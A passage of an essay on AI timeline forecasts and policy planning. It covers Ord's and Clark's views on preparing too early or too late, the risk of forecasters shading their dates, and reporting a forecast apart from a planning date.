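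In the distribution that Ord examines, even Kokotajlo gives only a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term. He gives 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. By these figures, someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

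Ord warns officials not to respond to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting until the date becomes clear, since by then only crude measures may be possible.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Policymakers may entrench useless or harmful measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so they may miss models that owe their abilities to longer reasoning.

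Governments can ease the dilemma by tying a measure to evidence instead of a date, so that they don't pay for safeguards years before they need them. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions frameworks that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. This works only if the evidence appears early enough. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the evidence appears one year before the danger, the safeguard will be ready two years too late.

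*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, divides risks in a similar way. It accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. The plan is therefore to prepare for some risks now and defer others until people know more about the capabilities involved.

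Governments can also start with whatever takes longest and would waste the least if transformative AI arrives late. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that building the capacity to govern such AI will take years and so must start before the technology exists. One of its authors, Bullock (2026), recommends avoiding over-regulation in the meantime. This is sensible, but new capacity reduces risk only when somebody uses it, and a government that expects transformative AI in two years may need rules as well as people who can write them.

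### What it costs to prepare too soon

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that independent testing organisations, better monitoring of the economy and more investment in AI companies' security are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. He thought these measures would almost certainly be insufficient if it arrived in 2026 or 2027, but worried that stronger ones would be regrettable if it didn't arrive that soon.

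Extreme security, for instance, would make life miserable for a company's staff and slow its research, and the company might later abandon it. Requiring outside testing before each release would add delay and could provoke a backlash. Clark thought the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, was a small example of such a backlash. Under the rule, these measures have a high *b*, so a planner should want a higher probability of early arrival before adopting them. They may still be worth it if preparing too late would be much worse.

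Early warnings can also make later ones less credible. Clark feared that if people dramatise a danger and it doesn't appear, policymakers will be less responsive to the next one. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of the AI 2027 scenario and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Ord notes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who gave 2027 a 20% chance could therefore lose credibility if the event didn't happen that year, even if they were perfectly calibrated.

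The chance of early arrival also lowers the expected value of slow work, such as founding a research field, training students or writing books. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. If the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80% of its expected value. Writing it is still the best choice if, without transformative AI in those five years, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project.

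That calculation depends heavily on the forecast. One commenter on the essay gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If that also made the book worthless, the book would have to be twice as good as the alternative. The commenter thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival, partly because the danger is greater then and partly because such work usually remains useful if AI comes later. Responding to similar arguments in an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord agrees that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages but rejects the advice to do only what pays off within a year or two. Ord would rather have different people specialise in different periods.

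The two disagree about how to divide the work. The commenter's argument doesn't require early arrival to be likely, and the commenter gives it only a 25% chance within two and a half years. Someone can reasonably spend most of their effort on a possibility they consider improbable if their effort matters most there.

Plans that take years to carry out also shouldn't change every time opinion does. Wiblin recalls widespread doubts about AI agents in the autumn of 2025. A government that cancelled a three-year programme then would have wanted it back by the new year.

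### Should forecasters shade their dates to influence people?

A published forecast can change what people do. If officials ignore a 10% chance of AI by 2029 but respond to a prediction that it will arrive in 2029, a forecaster who wants them to prepare may be tempted to predict that date.

Readers of *Broad Timelines* raised this issue about AI 2027, whose date was earlier than its authors' medians by the time they published it. One of the authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The author had probably also given some weight to telling people that things could change very soon, but wasn't sure this had affected the decision. The date therefore began as a real forecast, but a wish to warn people can become one of several reasons for keeping an early date.

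Another commenter defended early warnings by arguing that leaders in a field should tell the public about serious risks even when those risks are less than 50% likely. That is a good reason to publish the chance of early arrival prominently, but not to move the median forecast.

Forecasters who deliberately shift their dates also have to guess how people will react. Landau-Taylor, a critic of the movement to slow AI, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that its activists have only sped up development. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus contends that loud predictions of imminent AGI made AI companies more powerful and drowned out calmer predictions. Neither claim is easy to test, because it is hard to establish what would have happened without the warnings. But the same early date could plausibly persuade a government to prepare,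 an investor to buy more chips, and a rival country to hurry.

The strongest objection to shading a forecast early is that users can't then choose a date based on how bad being early or late would be for them. Under the invented distribution, a security team for which being late is nine times as bad as being early should be ready by 2029, while an organisation for which being early is three times as bad as being late should aim for 2040. If the forecaster publishes only 2029, the organisation can't work out its own date. Saying that the forecast leans early doesn't help unless the forecaster also gives the size of the adjustment, and readers who know the size can undo the adjustment, so it loses its intended effect.

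### Reporting the forecast and the plan separately

A forecaster can avoid these problems by publishing three things. Suppose the record of past errors, after shrinkage, justifies moving the hypothetical distribution one year earlier.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted forecast | Median 2034, 10th percentile 2029 |
| Correction for past errors | One year earlier, giving a median of 2033 and a 10th percentile of 2028 |
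| Planning date | 2028, if a year unprepared costs nine times as much as a year too soon |

The correction for past underestimation belongs in the forecast because it rests on evidence about accuracy. The forecaster then uses the corrected distribution to choose a planning date, and should state the costs assumed in that choice so that readers can substitute their own. The planning date should never be used as evidence that AI will come sooner.

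A full distribution may be too much for a general audience. One commenter on Ord's essay suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. When another asked how to explain timelines to friends, Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Either summary is nearly as short as giving a single year, and tells people about the risk of early arrival without presenting it as the most likely outcome.

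Keeping the entries separate also makes revisions easier to understand. If AI systems improve faster than expected, the forecaster changes the forecast, and the planning date moves with it. If the cost of preparing early halves, the planning date moves from the 10th percentile to about the 5th, but the forecast doesn't change.
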